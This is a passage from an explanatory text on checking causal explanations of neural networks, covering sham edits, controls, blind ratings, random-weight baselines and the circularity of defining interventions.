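With texts, the analyst can often write the missing version. For the article, adding ten neutral adjectives is a sham control for adding ten positive ones. Replacing ten neutral adjectives with positive ones makes the text more positive without making it longer. If the effects of polarity and length are additive, the replacement should change the score by as much as the difference between the effects of the two additions. These comparisons separate polarity from length, but not from other properties. If the positive adjectives are also more informal, for example, both comparisons would be wrong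 by the same amount.

### Positive and negative controls

Before testing the property of interest, an analyst can check the method on cases with known answers. A positive control is a change that should have a large effect, and a negative control is one that should have none. Goyal and colleagues ran both controls to check the image generator they used to estimate CaCE on coloured handwritten digits.

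In the positive control, the concept was the digit itself. The generator turned each digit into other digits, and the classifier's output changed by 0.152 on average. The highest possible value was about 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten class probabilities by 1, and the measure averages over all ten. The generator therefore produced about three quarters of the largest possible effect. The negative control used a dummy concept, added at random to half of the images. Its estimated effect was 0.003.

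If changing the digit had hardly affected the classifier, a small effect of colour would have meant little, because the generator might have been too weak to change anything. If the dummy concept had shown a large effect, the generator would have been producing effects of its own. Goyal and colleagues state that passing these tests does not show that an estimate is correct, while failing either one suggests that it is substantially wrong.

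Their negative control is also easy to pass. The main risk with a learned generator is that it changes other properties that usually accompany the concept, and a dummy concept that appears at random has no such properties. A harder control would be a mark in the corner of the image that appears mostly with one class. If the analyst blanks out that corner before the image reaches the classifier, the mark cannot affect the output, so any measured effect must come from other changes the generator made.

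Goyal and colleagues report these tests only for the coloured digits, so it is unknown whether the tests would have exposed the estimator that did badly on the coloured bars.

### Sham edits

Unlike controls, which test the method in general, a sham edit tests one particular result. It should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. Repainting a patch next to the car is a poor choice if the patch covers a bicycle or a shop sign, because the sham then has side effects that the real edit lacks, and subtracting its effect from the real edit's effect underestimates the car's effect. It is usually better to have the same image generator redraw the car as a similar car in the same place, so that both edited images share the generator's flaws.

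Sham edits also work on activations. Eftekharizadeh used a direction fitted to shuffled labels as a sham edit, and it accounted for most of the study's largest effect.

A sham edit can reveal only the side effects it shares with the real edit. Painting out a car also exposes the road behind it and may leave its shadow on the ground, while a sham edit that redraws the car does neither. The analyst has to decide whether such changes belong to the estimand. Removing a real car would also expose the road, but it would not leave a shadow.

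### Blind ratings of what should have stayed the same

People can check for accidental changes by rating the originals, the real edits and the sham edits in random order, without knowing which is which. The ratings should cover properties the edit was meant to preserve, such as the weather, the sharpness of the picture and whether there is a bicycle. The raters should not see the network's scores, which could influence their judgement of whether an edit worked.

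The aspect labels in Abraham and colleagues' restaurant reviews allow a check of this kind. They can show that an edit meant to make the service sound worse also made the food sound worse. But an edit that also made the review longer or angrier could pass the check, because the labels did not cover length or anger.

Software can compare some of these properties, such as word count and average brightness, more precisely than people can. Ratings and measurements both miss properties that nobody thought to include. People also miss changes they cannot see, such as faint patterns left by an image generator, and a network may respond to those changes. People cannot judge activations by eye, but the completeness and selectivity scores of Canby and colleagues provide a similar check.

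Checking a few edits is not enough to rule out accidental changes. If raters find none in 20 randomly chosen edits, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If they find none in 300, the limit falls to 1%.

### Repeating the intervention in other ways

An analyst can also carry out the same do(C = c) in several ways. To remove a car from an image, they could fill the gap by hand, have a generator redraw the scene, or photograph the street again after the car has left. To make an article more positive, they could replace adjectives, rewrite sentences, or change which facts come first.

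If the methods have different side effects but produce similar results, the intended change is the most likely cause. Agreement between methods that share a side effect is less convincing. For example, two generators trained on similar photographs might both remove the parking signs along with the car, which would make both results wrong in the same way.

If the results differ, at least one method affects the score other than through the property as defined, or the property covers things that affect the network differently. Averaging the results may not help. In the cholesterol example, the average would depend on how many experiments raised LDL and how many raised HDL, and would not predict the result of either kind. It is more useful to report each result with its method, and then split the property into parts that have consistent effects. For example, a single effect for "car" would hide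 a difference between the effects of vans and sports cars on the score.

### Comparing the result with untrained networks

Even a network that has learned nothing can appear to support an explanation. The title of the *Dead Salmons* paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

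*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the entire explanation method on networks of the same design with random weights. The analyst chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network and for B random ones. If b of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

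With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

In one experiment, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat this baseline only in the middle layers. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn to use that information. If a probe does not do significantly better on the trained network than on randomised ones, its success is therefore no evidence that the network learned to compute the information, though the layer may still contain it.

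The result depends on which parts of the network the analyst randomises. The paper used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before later layers process them, already reached an R² of about 0.45. With the same embeddings but random weights in all later layers, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model did significantly better than this by its final layers. This comparison measures what the trained layers after the embeddings contribute. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested what the whole model had learned.

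These baselines matter most for methods that search for the best-fitting explanation, such as distributed alignment search, because a flexible search can succeed on almost any network. The paper cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that such methods can, in general, find explanations even for random networks.

For a fixed edit such as painting out a car, the comparison is less useful. Suppose the edit lowers a trained network's score by 0.20 and hardly affects the random networks. This shows that training made the network sensitive to something in the edit, but that could be either the missing car or the smooth patch of paint, since a trained network may respond strongly to textures.

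### When no result could refute the explanation

All these checks can fail if the analyst uses the effects of the edits to decide which edits succeeded. Suppose an analyst believes that a network uses cars and paints them out of 100 photographs, but the score falls in only 60. The analyst then re-examines the other 40, notices leftover shadows and reflections, and discards those edits as failures. Some of them may really have failed. But the remaining 60 would support the explanation even if the falls had nothing to do with cars, because the analyst re-examined only the edits that contradicted it.

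Jørgensen and colleagues show that a natural definition of an intervention leads to this problem. They illustrate it with a dialogue about two correlated variables, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again without changing A. He finds an action that makes B equal to 5 and leaves A unchanged, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

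Sofia's final result was bound to match her prediction that A would stay unchanged, because she accepted only actions that left A unchanged. If B had caused A, truly setting B to 5 would have raised the average of A from 0 to 2.5 in this example, and she would have rejected that action as another intervention on A.

An action seems to count as a given intervention if it sets the chosen variables correctly, leaves every other variable depending on its direct causes as the model describes, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. Under this definition, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every test, including models with the arrows reversed.

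A different definition does not easily solve the problem. They list four reasonable requirements for a rule that decides which actions count as which interventions:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
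- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four requirements is equivalent to the circular one, so at least one requirement must be dropped. Without the second, for example, any action that gives total cholesterol the intended distribution can count as an intervention on it, whatever else the action does. In the cholesterol example, a model fitted to observational data predicts that one more unit of total cholesterol raises the measure of heart disease by 0.5. An experiment that adds one unit of LDL raises the measure by 2, which refutes the model. The circular rule would not have counted this experiment as an intervention on total cholesterol. The disadvantage of the new rule is that a fat-hand intervention can refute a correct model.

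Another option is to count only the simplest way to carry out an intervention. If people in a study of smoking also start a strict exercise routine, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. One could exclude this intervention because there are simpler ways to take up smoking. But which way is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can go left to one of three places, two with a reward of +1 and one with a reward of −1. A model predicts that going left gives a reward of +1 two thirds of the time. If the simplest way to go left is to choose a place at random, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always reaches the place with the reward of −1, and the prediction is wrong.

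An analyst explaining a neural network can avoid this circularity, because editing a photograph doesn't change the network. The analyst only has to check that the edit changed the right things in the image, and people can judge that without knowing the network's score. For pixels and other input features, a program can confirm that all other values stayed the same.

For concepts, the analyst can write down the criteria for an acceptable edit before running the network. For example, no part of the car should be visible, its shadow should be gone and the bicycle should be intact. Raters who have not seen the scores then apply these criteria to all 100 photographs, including the 60 in which the score fell. If the analyst later finds a new criterion by looking at the scores, such as removing the car's reflections from shop windows, they can add it and test the explanation again on new photographs.
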